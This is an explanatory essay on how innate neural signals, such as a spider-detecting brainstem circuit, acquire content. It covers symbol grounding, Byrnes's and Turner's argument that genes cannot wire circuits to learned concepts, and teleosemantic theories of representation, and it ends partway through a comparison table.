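# What innate signals are about: symbol grounding, biological function and learned concepts

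## The question, and the symbol grounding problem behind it

An innate signal is activity in a brain circuit whose wiring and trigger come from the genes. Hunger and pain depend on such circuits, as do some fears and the reward an animal gets from a sweet taste. These circuits can work without any knowledge of the world, but in adults they also respond to things a person can know about only through learning, such as an overdrawn bank account or the name of a disease. Neuroscientists want to know how this happens. Philosophers of mind also ask what the activity of such a circuit represents, and whether learned thoughts get any of their meaning from it.

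*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) describes a circuit low in the brain that fires at the sight of a skittering spider. The circuit responds to crude visual features, roughly blobs and textures of motion, and it arouses the body and turns the eyes towards whatever moved. None of this requires having learned what a spider is. Byrnes offers the circuit as an illustration of a general design, and is not certain which part of the midbrain does the visual processing. A person is also alarmed when a friend mentions a spider on the wall behind them, even though no spider is in view and the sound of the sentence has nothing in common with the look of a running spider.

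The pattern of blobs and motion is a *cue*, a sensory pattern that triggers a circuit and tends to accompany something that matters to the animal. The person's knowledge about spiders depends on a *learned concept*, a representation acquired during life that groups things together and can be used when none of them is present. For example, someone with the concept of a spider can wonder whether Iceland has any.

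The *content* of a mental or neural state is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is correct or mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates this with a belief about the weather. Whether the belief that today is sunny is true depends both on the weather and on its being a belief about sunshine. A belief that today is hot could be false on the same sunny day. *Misrepresentation* happens when a state occurs but what it represents is not the case. Many philosophers hold that something counts as a representation only if it could misrepresent. By that standard, smoke does not represent fire, because smoke without fire is not a mistake.

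Byrnes says that if we call the spider-detecting circuit a detector of venomous spiders, then it can make mistakes. Its false positives would include centipedes and harmless spiders, and its false negatives would include an odd-looking venomous spider that keeps still. Whether we should call it a detector of venomous spiders is the question in dispute.

### Three things the alarm could be about

The alarm might be about the cue. It would then mean something like "small thing moving in that jerky way", and a centipede that moved that way would set it off correctly.

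Or it might be about a kind of thing in the world, most obviously spiders, but possibly venomous spiders or danger in general. Byrnes adds in a footnote that any image classifier responds to some inputs its name does not cover. If one bizarre visual pattern, unrelated to spiders and seen about once in a hundred lifetimes, happened to go with danger, recoiling from it would have helped our ancestors. That pattern would then also have shaped the circuit, and "spider detector" would be a slightly wrong description of what the circuit evolved to do.

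The remaining candidate is the learned concept itself, an internal state of the person's brain. It is worth considering because the concept is active in every case, including the friend's remark, when there is no spider-like motion and may be no spider.

Referring to spiders is different from referring to the concept of a spider, which exists only in the heads of people who have learned it. Removing every spider from a house would leave the residents' concept unchanged. If the alarm were about the concept, it would be correct whenever the person thought about spiders, even if the thought was that the room contained none. The two are easy to confuse because the alarm reaches the adult through the concept. Similarly, a fuel gauge moves because of a current in a wire, but it indicates the fuel level, not the current.

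The candidates give different verdicts on particular cases. In each row of this table the alarm has just gone off.

| What happened | Alarm is about the cue | Alarm is about spiders | Alarm is about the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spider runs across the floor and the person recognises it | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A centipede runs across the floor and the person recognises it as a centipede | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
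| A friend truthfully reports a spider behind the person | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| A friend reports a spider as a joke | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |

Most people would say the victim of the joke was frightened over nothing, which is evidence that the adult's alarm is not about the concept. The truthful report is evidence that it is not about the cue either, because the alarm would then be a mistake even though the spider is there. But we cannot learn much about the infant from either case, because the infant has no concept of a spider and cannot understand the friend's sentence. The signal's content might change as the person learns, or it might stay the same while the concept that now triggers the signal has its own content.

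So there are three questions here, and it helps to keep them apart:

- What does the innate signal represent?
- How does it become connected to a learned concept?
- What does the connected state, the adult's alarmed thought of a spider, then represent?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A full wiring diagram from the cortex to the brainstem would explain how a sentence can raise the heart rate, but not whether the alarm is about spiders or a way of moving. Someone could hold that the infant's signal is only about motion and still think that the adult's thought is about spiders. A sceptic could deny that the infant's signal has any content and treat the detector as only a trigger, like a doorbell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of why a state represents anything at all from the question of why it represents one thing in particular,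 and notes that the debate has mostly concerned the second.

### The dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), by the psychologist Stevan Harnad, presents a well-known modern version of the puzzle about how inner states get their meaning. It argues against the theory that thinking is manipulating symbols, as a computer program does. Symbols in this technical sense are physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer. Explicit rules, themselves made of tokens, determine how the tokens combine based only on their shapes. The whole system must also allow a systematic interpretation, in which tokens stand for objects and strings of tokens describe states of affairs. A thermostat is not a symbol system because, although it behaves in accordance with a rule about temperature, that rule isn't explicitly represented inside it.

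Harnad asked where the interpretation of symbols comes from. In a book it comes from the reader, and the same seems true of a computer's symbols, whose meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". But the meanings in our heads cannot depend on a further reader. The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how a system's symbols can mean something to the system itself and not only to an outside interpreter.

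Harnad illustrates the problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. If you had to learn Chinese as a second language from this book alone, you might look up the word for "zebra", find the characters for "horse" and "stripes", look those up, and find only more characters. This would be very hard but perhaps not hopeless, because people who decipher ancient scripts do something close to it, relying on a first language and their experience of the world. If you had to learn Chinese this way as your *first* language, you would have nothing to rely on, and every definition would lead to more meaningless shapes. Harnad thought that a mind made purely of symbols would be in this second position.

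Harnad rejected the usual reply, that symbols get their meaning once somebody connects the system to the world "in the right way". He thought this assumed away the difficulty, since finding the right way to connect symbols to objects is almost the whole problem of cognition. He presented his problem alongside John Searle's Chinese room argument, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Searle was concerned with understanding, whereas Harnad asked how symbols inside a system can be meaningful whether or not the system understands anything. Harnad's version is therefore more useful for brainstem circuits, which presumably understand nothing.

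Byrnes borrowed the name for a related difficulty in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), and the May 2026 version of his paper on social instincts still states it in those terms. He thinks of a person's learned knowledge as an enormous store of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Some of these patterns have to set off the right innate reactions, but nothing in a pattern's form shows that it concerns spiders. The brainstem is in roughly the same position with the cortex as the learner is with the dictionary. But Byrnes has a different standard of success, since he wants the patterns grounded at least well enough for the appropriate instinct to respond. A mechanism that reliably turned the friend's remark into alarm would meet that standard and answer the question about connection, but it would not by itself show what the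 alarm, or the thought behind it, is about.

### Icons, feature detectors and names

Harnad's own solution builds meaning up from the senses. He starts with two human abilities: *discriminating*, which means judging whether two things are the same and how alike they are, and *identifying*, which means giving the same name to every member of a category.

Discrimination needs only what he calls iconic representations, which are analog copies of the patterns that objects project onto the sense organs, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. To compare two horses, the brain can in effect lay one icon over the other and register the mismatch. Icons don't work for identification because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. The icon of a horse seen at dusk may be closer to that of a mule than to that of another horse.

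To identify something, the brain has to filter its icon down to the features that reliably separate members of its category from anything likely to be confused with them. The output is a categorical representation. Harnad allowed that some filters may be innate, but evolution could hardly have provided one for every category people would come to need, so most must come from experience. He proposed that a neural network could learn them from icons paired with feedback about their correct names. In *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, Harnad (1993) suggested that our detectors for stripes might be largely inborn, while those for horses took some real learning. The spider circuit would belong with the largely inborn detectors. Researchers disagree over whether a proper solution may rely on anything inborn, and Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, hold every proposal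 to what they call the "zero semantical commitment condition".

The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, and other symbols can be built out of them. If "horse" and "stripes" are each connected to a detector, then "zebra" can be the string "horse & stripes", and it inherits their grounding. Someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one at first sight. This is an attractive account of the friend's remark too, because it explains how a sentence can tell a listener something about the world while the listener is looking the other way.

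### Features or category?

The scheme does not explain what makes a detector's output the name of a particular category. Suppose the horse detector responds to a certain outline. Its output then correlates with horses, but at least as closely with the outline. Harnad thought the connection between a representation and its object posed no difficulty because it is purely causal. But the horse causes the output by way of the outline and the image on the retina, so all three are causes, and causation alone does not determine which of them the output is about. Combining symbols does not solve the problem, because if "horse" referred to horse-like outlines, "zebra" would refer to striped horse-like outlines, and every inference between strings of symbols would still go through.

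Harnad had already conceded part of this. He wrote that an icon no more means its object than a camera image does, and that categorical representations do not yet mean anything either, because they are only "an inert taxonomy". In 1993 he was firmer, calling it a mistake to assign semantics to a feature detector. He held that meaning, if it arises, belongs to a whole system that can form propositions and deal with the objects they concern. Even then, he did not equate grounding with meaning, and said he was betting that a robot with all our capacities would have both. This implies that the infant's alarm in the spider example, taken alone, has no content and cannot be mistaken about a centipede.

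Christiansen and Chater (1993), in *Symbol Grounding*, argued that the difficulty returns for learned categories, whose content the theory is supposed to explain. People sometimes take a pattern of shadows at night for a person. If the content of a concept is whatever the concept correlates with, then someone who does this never had the concept PERSON. They had PERSON-OR-PATTERN-OF-SHADOWS and applied it correctly. The learning period cannot fix the content in a way that makes later slips errors, because any finite set of examples fits many concepts. The only evidence of which one the learner formed is how they respond to new cases, including the supposed slips. Counting only good viewing conditions does not help either. Daylight is good for detecting persons, but night is good for detecting persons-or-shadows, so one has to know the concept before saying which conditions are good.

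Harnad replied with a story about foragers who live on mushrooms. Some mushrooms are edible, but others that look much the same make the eater ill, and the foragers start to call these "toadstools". When foragers get a case wrong, they fall sick or go hungry while a friend eats well, and this feedback trains their internal networks until they sort the mushrooms properly. For Harnad, error is simply eating the wrong kind or leaving the right kind alone, regardless of what mushrooms and toadstools "really" are.

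This supplies a standard of error outside the correlation and is a better answer than an appeal to good viewing conditions, but it does not settle what the forager's category is about. The same bouts of sickness would train a category of poisonous mushrooms, of mushrooms with a certain look, or of things that upset the stomach. Harnad says that the foragers clearly have it in mind to eat what they take to be edible, but having something in mind is what a theory of content has to explain. The training also depends on nausea and hunger, which are themselves innate signals. There is more reason to think the learned category is about poison if nausea represents poison than if it represents only a state of the gut. The innate signal can therefore supply a standard of correctness for the learned category only once something settles what the signal is for, which theories of biological function try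 to explain.

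## The argument that genes cannot point to a learned concept

An innate alarm circuit can respond to the thought of a spider only if something connects it to the neurons that carry the thought. Genes lay down the connection between the eye and the brainstem, but Steven Byrnes and the AI researcher Alex Turner have both argued that genes cannot lay down this one, because nothing determines in advance which neurons will carry the thought.

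### Learning and steering

The argument relies on a division of the brain that Byrnes explains in his post *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (last revised January 2026). The part he calls the Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what neuroscience might offer AI safety, gives his rough estimate as 96%. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It contains the circuits for innate drives and sends the Learning Subsystem rewards and other training signals.

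A part of the brain learns from scratch, in Byrnes's sense, if its early outputs help the animal no more often than chance and become useful only through learning. He compares the cortex to a memory system, which is valuable to an adult but has nothing to recall at birth. Genes can still specify the cortex's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns, so it isn't a blank slate. An animal whose cortex learns from scratch can also have instincts. Byrnes imagines a bird born with a brainstem that can distinguish good songs from bad ones but has no instructions for singing. The bird would learn to sing by trial and error, and we would still call its song innate.

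The steering part can also change with experience, but only in narrow ways. For example, a circuit in the hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights, which requires little more than a running count of wins.

Each part has its own sensory systems. The visual cortex belongs to the learning part, while the steering part relies on the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system in the midbrain (Asterisk, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*). *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes other brainstem areas that do similar work for sound and taste. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the mouse run.

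### The premises

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance called Rita makes a political remark that implies she thinks he is stupid. He believes that an innate drive to be liked makes this hurt. But he had to learn who Rita is, what politics is and how a remark can imply an insult. If the genome wires the right neurons to the drive, we still need to know how it could identify them. Learning might find the connection instead, but it would need some signal that indicates when the answer is right.

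Turner made the point more general in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), using the fear of death as the main example. Taken together, the two posts give the following argument:

1. People learn concepts such as death, family and insult during their own lives.
2. Nothing fixes in advance which neurons will carry such a concept, or what pattern of activity will stand for it.
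3. A circuit that genes specify can respond only to signals that arrive at a known place in a known code.
4. Therefore genes cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about death, and only then.

Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about family, cheating on a partner and who has higher status. The post compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI system to value trees. The trained system may well have a concept of a tree, but before training, the programmer cannot write code that will find it.

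The argument still allows genes to use many inputs. Turner accepts that genes could build a detector for cute faces, because the detector could take its input from the output cells of the retina, whose position is predictable. Genes could use taste and the state of the body in the same way. Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that respond to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food more rewarding and lowering fertility. So the argument allows for an infant's alarm at jerky movement, but not for a prewired alarm at the sentence "there's a spider behind you".

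Turner also presents the matter as a three-way choice, in which at least one option must be true:

- Genes have overcome the obstacle, and AI developers could overcome it too.
- Genes have overcome it in a way that AI developers cannot copy.
- Genes cannot directly address most of the interesting events and concepts in human thought.

Turner argues for the last of these. The difference between the other two matters to engineers, but under either one, an innate circuit could detect a learned concept.

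### Are the concepts really learned?

Nobody is born with the concept of an overdrawn bank account. The broader claim that the whole cortex learns from scratch is less certain, and Byrnes says he is not sure whether it is a mainstream view. To support the claim, he cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who hold that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond.

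Experiments on newborns are hard to interpret, though. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns who stick out their tongues are imitating an adult, since they also do it in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Even a clear result in a three-month-old would not show that an ability was inborn, because the infant has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

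Turner notes that concepts could be inaccessible to the genome even if the cortex did not learn from scratch. The argument only requires that people learn the particular concept.

Some concepts may not be entirely learned. A commenter on Turner's post suggested that people are born with a coarse model of the world, which includes other humans, and that learning only refines it. Innate rewards could then depend on the coarse model. The commenter based this on a mathematical theory of agency, not on evidence about brains. If it were true, the argument would still apply to the concept of debt but no longer to the concept of a person.

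### Could the location be predictable?

Concepts might still form in roughly the same places in everybody. The cortex could learn edges in one region, shapes in the next and people further along. A circuit that genes had connected to that last region would then respond to thoughts about people.

Turner replies that functional brain areas develop very differently in people born blind, which suggests that their concept of a person forms somewhere other than the usual place. An innate circuit connected to the usual place would miss the concept, and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on that circuit. Since people born blind do care about others, Turner concludes that there is probably no such circuit, or that it isn't an important cause of caring about people.

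This reply isn't decisive, though Turner later called it that. It shows that functional areas can move, but not that the neurons for the concept of a person move with them. A commenter raised this objection and added that neuroscientists have little idea how a brain's physical layout corresponds to its computations. Even if those neurons do move, that rules out only circuits that depend on location, as Turner acknowledges.

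Turner gave explicit probabilities, which varied considerably. In the original post, Turner put the chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at under 4%. After talking with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Turner put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at about 8%.

In August 2022 Turner lowered this to 3%, partly because of an old dispute in the study of animal behaviour. Konrad Lorenz held that chicks are born with a tendency to peck. His critic Lehrman cited work by Kuo that traced pecking back to movements the chick makes inside the egg. If even pecking develops this way, Turner had less reason to expect ready-made circuits for abstract thoughts.

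In October 2024 Turner raised the estimated probability that the conclusion was wrong to 30%, because of gradient routing, a way of training artificial neural networks that gives some control over where in the network particular things are learned. Turner did not know whether genes do anything similar in the cortex, but if they can, even roughly, a concept's location is more predictable than the argument assumes. I would not put much weight on the exact figures, but it is notable that Turner's estimate rose that high.

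### Finding a concept without an address

Perhaps genes don't need to specify in advance where in the brain a concept will form. One commenter described a deliberately crude scheme in which genes store a handful of tree images. Once the brain has developed, some process finds the neuron that responds most strongly to those images and connects it to the innate circuit. The genes would only have to supply a few examples of trees, without defining exactly what counts as one.

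The commenter thought this could work for death too. The examples might be whatever follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, or leaves other creatures unable to act. This would also explain why people's reactions become uncertain in unfamiliar cases, which a few ancestral examples would not settle.

Turner accepted that some possible genomes could do this but thought it unlikely that ours does, partly because ideas like "unable to act" are also hard to reach. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, pointed out that children often have to be told that death is bad and that the dead person is not just asleep or far away. If the aversion to death were built in, Pope would expect it to appear as soon as a child discovered the concept. Pope also thought that cultures differ too much in their ideas of death for this to work. The commenter replied that the ideas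 need to share only a core, for instance that a dead lion can no longer kill you, but conceded that the fear of death might come from other fears instead.

I think Pope's point about children is good evidence against a built-in fear of death, but it doesn't refute the general scheme. A bigger problem for the scheme is that a few examples always fit many concepts. The neuron that responds most to ten pictures of trees might represent foliage. And before the process can use an example, an innate detector has to recognise from a cue that the example is present. The scheme is then a form of learning in which cues supervise the connection.

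A simpler version shows this more clearly. Another commenter suggested that genes could build a face detector and have the brain store the face it sees most in early childhood. Turner agreed that this was possible, but said it would not locate the concept of family. An adopted child would store the face of an adoptive parent. That is a reasonable result, but the circuit would be responding to a familiar face rather than to the concept of family.

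### Older circuits and the body

A reviewer of Turner's post gave a different reply, based on evolutionary history. Animals were finding food and avoiding danger long before they had a cortex, so the circuits for these tasks already existed when the cortex evolved. The reviewer argued that evolution connected the cortex to these older circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The cortex learns partly by predicting bodily signals. If seeing a lion makes the heart race, the cortex learns a model of lions that includes a racing heart, so the concept is connected to the older circuits from the start. The reviewer thought anyone could check this by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and noticing the body's response.

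Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this, but asked whether anyone knew it to be true and what evidence showed that genes can access abstract concepts this way. The exercise with the armed stranger doesn't answer these questions, because it shows that a thought can set off a bodily reaction, which everyone in the debate accepts, but not how the two became connected. The reply also requires influence to run both ways. The cortex's prediction of a racing heart must be able to drive the older circuit, because predicting a racing heart doesn't by itself make the heart race.

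This still seems to me the most plausible reply, because it explains why the connection would form reliably in people whose brains are organised differently. But it is compatible with the argument's third premise, since bodily signals arrive at places that genes can specify, and experience then links those signals to the learned concept.

### Heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to the argument using evidence from behaviour genetics, which studies how far genetic differences explain differences between people. He cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, which found an average heritability of 0.49, meaning that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in a typical trait. For political values the figure was about 40%. Miller also thought that the argument would imply that genes cannot build hearts and retinas, which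 they do without having to "scan" a finished one. He saw no reason why a fear of death should be different.

Turner and Pope replied that they had never denied that genes influence values. They were asking how genes do so, which we can't learn from heritability. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable although our ancestors were hardly selected for it. Genes might affect it by changing how quickly certain brain regions learn. Byrnes added that people with different innate rewards tend to gradually adopt different ways of living and thinking, which would also explain why many traits become more heritable with age.

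These answers seem right to me. The comparison with the heart fails because building an organ is different from connecting a circuit to a concept whose location depends unpredictably on experience. One of Turner's commenters proposed a better test, which is to look for a gene whose only visible effect is to change how its carriers think about something like seeking power. Such a gene would show that the genome has fine control over a concept, however indirect the mechanism. The commenter admitted that ruling out other effects would be difficult.

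Some of the disagreement came from the phrase "directly specified". Nearly everyone's visual cortex has edge detectors, but Turner does not count these as directly specified, because they develop through visual experience. Another commenter thought that if brains reliably end up the same way, the genome has in effect specified the result. To make the question more exact, the commenter proposed comparing how much information a person's genome *g* and environment *e* each carry about *h*(*g*, *e*), some property of the resulting brain, such as a particular bias.

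This works only for properties that vary. If everyone feared death, neither *g* nor *e* would carry any information about who did. For shared properties, a better test, which the commenter also suggested, is whether changing the genes would alter the property more easily than changing the environment. By that standard, a fear of death could be largely genetic even if no innate circuit detected thoughts of death.

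Miller also noted that jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators coming from behind, and argued that such eyes encode a fear of death in a real sense, whatever the details of the wiring. Turner agreed that evolution has made people afraid when death seems likely, and denied only that any circuit fires exactly when someone thinks about death. The two claims are compatible because what a mechanism evolved to do is different from what it takes as input.

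### A limit on wiring

If the argument is sound, genes cannot connect a circuit to a concept that the animal has yet to learn. Learning could still form the connection later, for example by storing examples or predicting bodily signals. Byrnes has his own detailed proposal, in which innate signals serve as teaching signals.

Even if the spider circuit can respond only to patterns of light on the retina, it may still be about spiders. According to the argument, the circuit has no access to the concept of a spider, but being about spiders is a relation to the animals, not to anyone's concept of them. Spiders lived around our ancestors long before any of those ancestors had a word for them, and on some theories the history of a circuit's usefulness can determine what it refers to.

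A smoke alarm shows that a device can have a standard of correctness that goes beyond its inputs. The alarm responds to particles in the air, and nothing inside it stands for the idea of a fire. We still say that it gave a false alarm when someone burns the toast, because people install smoke alarms to warn them of fires. That purpose comes from the people who made and installed the alarm. An innate circuit would have to get its purpose from natural selection, and philosophers disagree about whether selection can provide one.

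The inference would also prove too much. The visual cortex also gets its information about the world through the retina. If a system could be about only the signals that reach it, an adult who looked at a spider and thought "that's a spider" would be thinking about patterns of light rather than about the spider.

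## Theories that derive content from biological function

The simplest causal theory of content, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the crude causal theory, holds that a state is about whatever causes it. Like the account of learned categories that Christiansen and Chater criticised, it does not allow for error. If a centipede set off the spider alarm, the alarm would be about centipedes too.

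Replacing causes with correlations doesn't help. Nicholas Shea, in *Naturalising Representational Content* (2013), points out that any inner state correlates with many things, often most strongly with the wrong one. A state that roughly tracks predators may track a certain shadow on the retina much more closely. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for things on the right. Yet the wearer's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so information alone gives no reason to say they misrepresent it.

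An account of content also needs a fact about what the state is *supposed* to correspond to. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that base this fact on biological function.

### Proper functions

A heart is supposed to pump blood, and a heart that can't is defective. Teleosemantic theories try to use this more familiar standard to explain what makes a representation correct.

Most of these theories rely on the idea of a *proper function*, which depends on past selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Karen Neander's 1991 definition. Under this definition, the proper function of an item in an organism is to do whatever earlier items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces the item.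 Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors, so only the pumping is a proper function.

An organ's function comes from what ancestral organs did, so an organ can have a function it cannot perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. Similarly, Millikan notes in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that when one mechanism makes another under abnormal conditions, the product may lack the structure it needs to perform its own function.

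A trait can also lose a function. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but a penguin's flippers are not defective because they are useless for flying. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection when assigning functions. On that view, a spider detector might lose its function in a population that had lived for a very long time without dangerous spiders.

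A theory of content can't rely on the kind of purpose that people give a smoke alarm, because people's intentions already have content. Natural selection involves no intentions, and to say that a heart has malfunctioned is only to compare it with what past hearts did that helped them spread. In one rival account, Robert Cummins identified a part's function with its contribution to some capacity of the whole system. Defenders of the historical account reply that this doesn't explain what makes a part defective, which a theory of misrepresentation must explain.

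### One hundred firings

An invented record shows how much the theories differ. Suppose the spider detector fired 100 times in our ancestors:

- 10 times at venomous spiders
- 60 times at harmless spiders
- 30 times at other crawling things

Suppose also that all 100 creatures were small and moved in the same jerky way, and that the ancestor pulled back from every one. Pulling back from the venomous spiders prevented ten bites. None of the other creatures in the record could have done any harm.

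Selection could easily favour such a detector. If each reaction reduced fitness by *c* and each avoided bite raised it by *b*, the total gain was 10*b* − 100*c*, which is positive whenever *b* is more than ten times *c*. A bite that might kill is much worse than the effort of ten reactions. All five theories below can accept this history, but they disagree about what the firings represented.

### Dretske: the function of indicating

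Fred Dretske started from a strict notion of *indication*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an event of type R indicates a condition C if and only if C in fact obtains and

P(C | R) = 1,

given certain background or "channel" conditions. Nothing can indicate what isn't so, and therefore indication alone leaves no room for error. Dretske made room by adding function: a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it may fail to perform that function.

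In the invented record, the probability of a venomous spider given a firing is 0.1, of any spider 0.7, and of a small crawling thing 1. So even the ten firings at venomous spiders did not indicate venomous spiders, and selection can't have favoured the detector for indicating them. The content that fits Dretske's rule is "small crawling thing". With that content, the detector was never wrong in the record, though it would be wrong if it fired at a flickering shadow.

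A defender of Dretske could add the absence of centipedes and the like to the channel conditions. The probability of a spider would then rise to 1, and the 30 other firings would become mistakes. But the defender needs a reason for choosing those conditions. Choosing them because a spider detector works well in them would be circular, which is the problem Christiansen and Chater found with good viewing conditions.

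Dretske also had doubts about innate detectors. In 1986 he argued that an animal with a fixed way of detecting something has no determinate representation of it, because the animal's internal state could equally well represent the nearer sign. Only an animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing can represent it determinately. By that standard the infant's alarm would have no determinate content, though the adult's might. One objection, given in the encyclopedia, is that this requirement seems to rule out all innate perceptual representation. Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general rule by 1988.

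### Millikan: what the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan treats a representation as a message between two mechanisms, a *producer* that makes it and a *consumer* that acts on it. Selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. They can be parts of one brain or separate animals.

Millikan's standard example is the beaver that slaps its tail on the water, which makes nearby beavers dive for cover. On her theory, the meaning of the splash depends on the past occasions when diving at a splash helped beavers survive and so helped to preserve the habit. Diving helped on those occasions because the splash corresponded to danger at that place and time, so that is what the splash means. A splash with no danger near it is false, and the beavers that dive waste their energy. A single rule covers the whole set of signals, since each splash means danger at the place and time it occurs.

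Put generally, the content of a representation is the condition it must correspond to if the consumer is to perform its function in the way that explains the past success of such consumers. Beavers also needed oxygen on every successful dive, which might suggest that a splash means there is oxygen in the air. Several interpreters avoid this by counting only conditions specific to the signal, which excludes oxygen because it is there whether or not a beaver has splashed.

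In the spider example, the producer is the visual circuit and the consumer is whatever makes the person pull back. Pulling back contributed to survival only when a venomous spider was present. Each firing therefore meant something like "venomous spider here, now", and 90 of the 100 firings were mistaken.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that adding functions to correlations gives us only devices that work or don't work, not anything true or false. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that Millikan's theory doesn't build content out of correlations. A correlation is a statistical relation between types of thing, such as tree rings and the ages of trees, whereas a correspondence holds between one particular signal and one particular state of affairs. The receiver's function determines which correspondence the signal is supposed to have, and a signal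 that lacks it is false. For example, a firing of the spider record makes a venomous spider only 10% likely, yet each firing is either right or wrong.

### Papineau: when the behaviour pays

Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives a similar rule that is easy to apply. Suppose a consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and its biological purpose is to achieve an end E. Then R represents the condition C that ensures that B will lead to E.

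Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and respond by running into trees, looking up or looking down, respectively. Papineau imagines a case in which clouds and aeroplanes cause the vast majority of eagle calls. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up helps only when there is an eagle. False alarms bring no benefit, however common they are, so signalling clouds or aeroplanes is not part of the call's function. Papineau compares this with sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

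A mistake can also turn out well by luck. If someone pulled back from a harmless spider and so avoided a falling branch, the alarm would have been useful but still false, because its function is to fit behaviour to venomous spiders and this spider was harmless.

If the end is to avoid being bitten, Papineau's rule, like Millikan's, counts 90 firings as mistakes. But the rule gives a definite content only once we have settled what the consumer, here the withdrawal system, is for. Papineau assigns each part of an organism a specific function, the most immediate effect it should have as a component of the larger system. The heart's specific function is to pump, since faulty lungs can stop oxygen from circulating even when the heart does its job perfectly. Someone might argue in the same way that the withdrawal system's job is only to get the body away from whatever moved. The behaviour would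 then succeed with any crawling thing, and the number of mistakes would drop from 90 to none.

### Neander: what the system responds to

Neander begins with the producer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theory, a sensory state R represents C, and not some nearer link in the causal chain, if it meets two conditions:

1. Selection favoured the sensory system for producing R in response to C.
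2. If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to the nearer link, this was because responding to the nearer link was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

Responding here means reacting to a cause. The detector responds to light on the retina as a means of responding to the thing that reflected the light, so the content concerns something on the floor.

The content doesn't include venom, however. Venom makes no difference to what the detector does, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had. If the circuit reacts only to size and movement, the content doesn't include being a spider either. Under Neander's rule it is then "small thing moving jerkily", and none of the 100 firings was mistaken. A damaged detector might still fire falsely, for example at something large looming overhead.

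Neander offered this only as a theory of sensory representation. It can't cover every thought, because people can think about future events, which can't cause their present thoughts. But it was meant for cases like innate detectors.

### Shea: what explains the success

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from what a system achieves. A *task function* is an outcome that the system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. The outcome must also have a history that explains why the system keeps producing it, such as natural selection, learning or a contribution to the organism's survival, though deliberate design can take the place of this history. If a detector made people pull back from spiders on either side, near or far, pulling back would plausibly be a task function.

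An inner state represents C if its correlation with C plays an *unmediated* part in explaining how the system performs its task functions. The part is mediated if the explanation also depends on C's correlation with something else.

If we explain the ten avoided bites by saying that the detector's firing correlates with jerky movement, we have to add that things that move jerkily are sometimes venomous spiders. An explanation that mentions spiders in general also needs an addition, that some spiders are venomous. A correlation with venomous spiders explains the avoided bites without any addition, so the content is "venomous spider", and again 90 of the firings were mistaken.

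A signal can be about something it correlates with at only 10%, even if it correlates with something else at 70% or 100%. Shea denies that the stronger correlation automatically determines content, and notes that even an extremely weak one might help an animal avoid predators, because being eaten is so harmful. A 10% chance can also be a large increase. If the chance of a venomous spider at any given moment were one in ten thousand, a firing would raise it a thousandfold, to 10%.

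Shea accepts some indeterminacy in content. "Venomous spider" and "small crawling thing with a dangerous bite" would explain the detector's success about equally well, and he would not insist on choosing between them. He also allows that content can come from structure instead of correlation. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire at particular places, and the way they activate one another mirrors the distances between those places, so the rat can use them like a map. A single alarm signal is too simple to get its content this way.

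### Comparing the results

The table is based on the assumptions that the end in Papineau's rule is avoiding bites and that the channel conditions in Dretske's rule are those of the whole record.

| Theory | What determines the content | What a firing represents | Mistakes in 100 firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What the state has the function of indicating with probability 1 | Small crawling thing | 0 |
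| Millikan | The condition that explains the consumer's past success | Venomous spider here, now | 90 |
| Papineau | The condition that ensures the behaviour achieves its end | Venomous spider | 90 |
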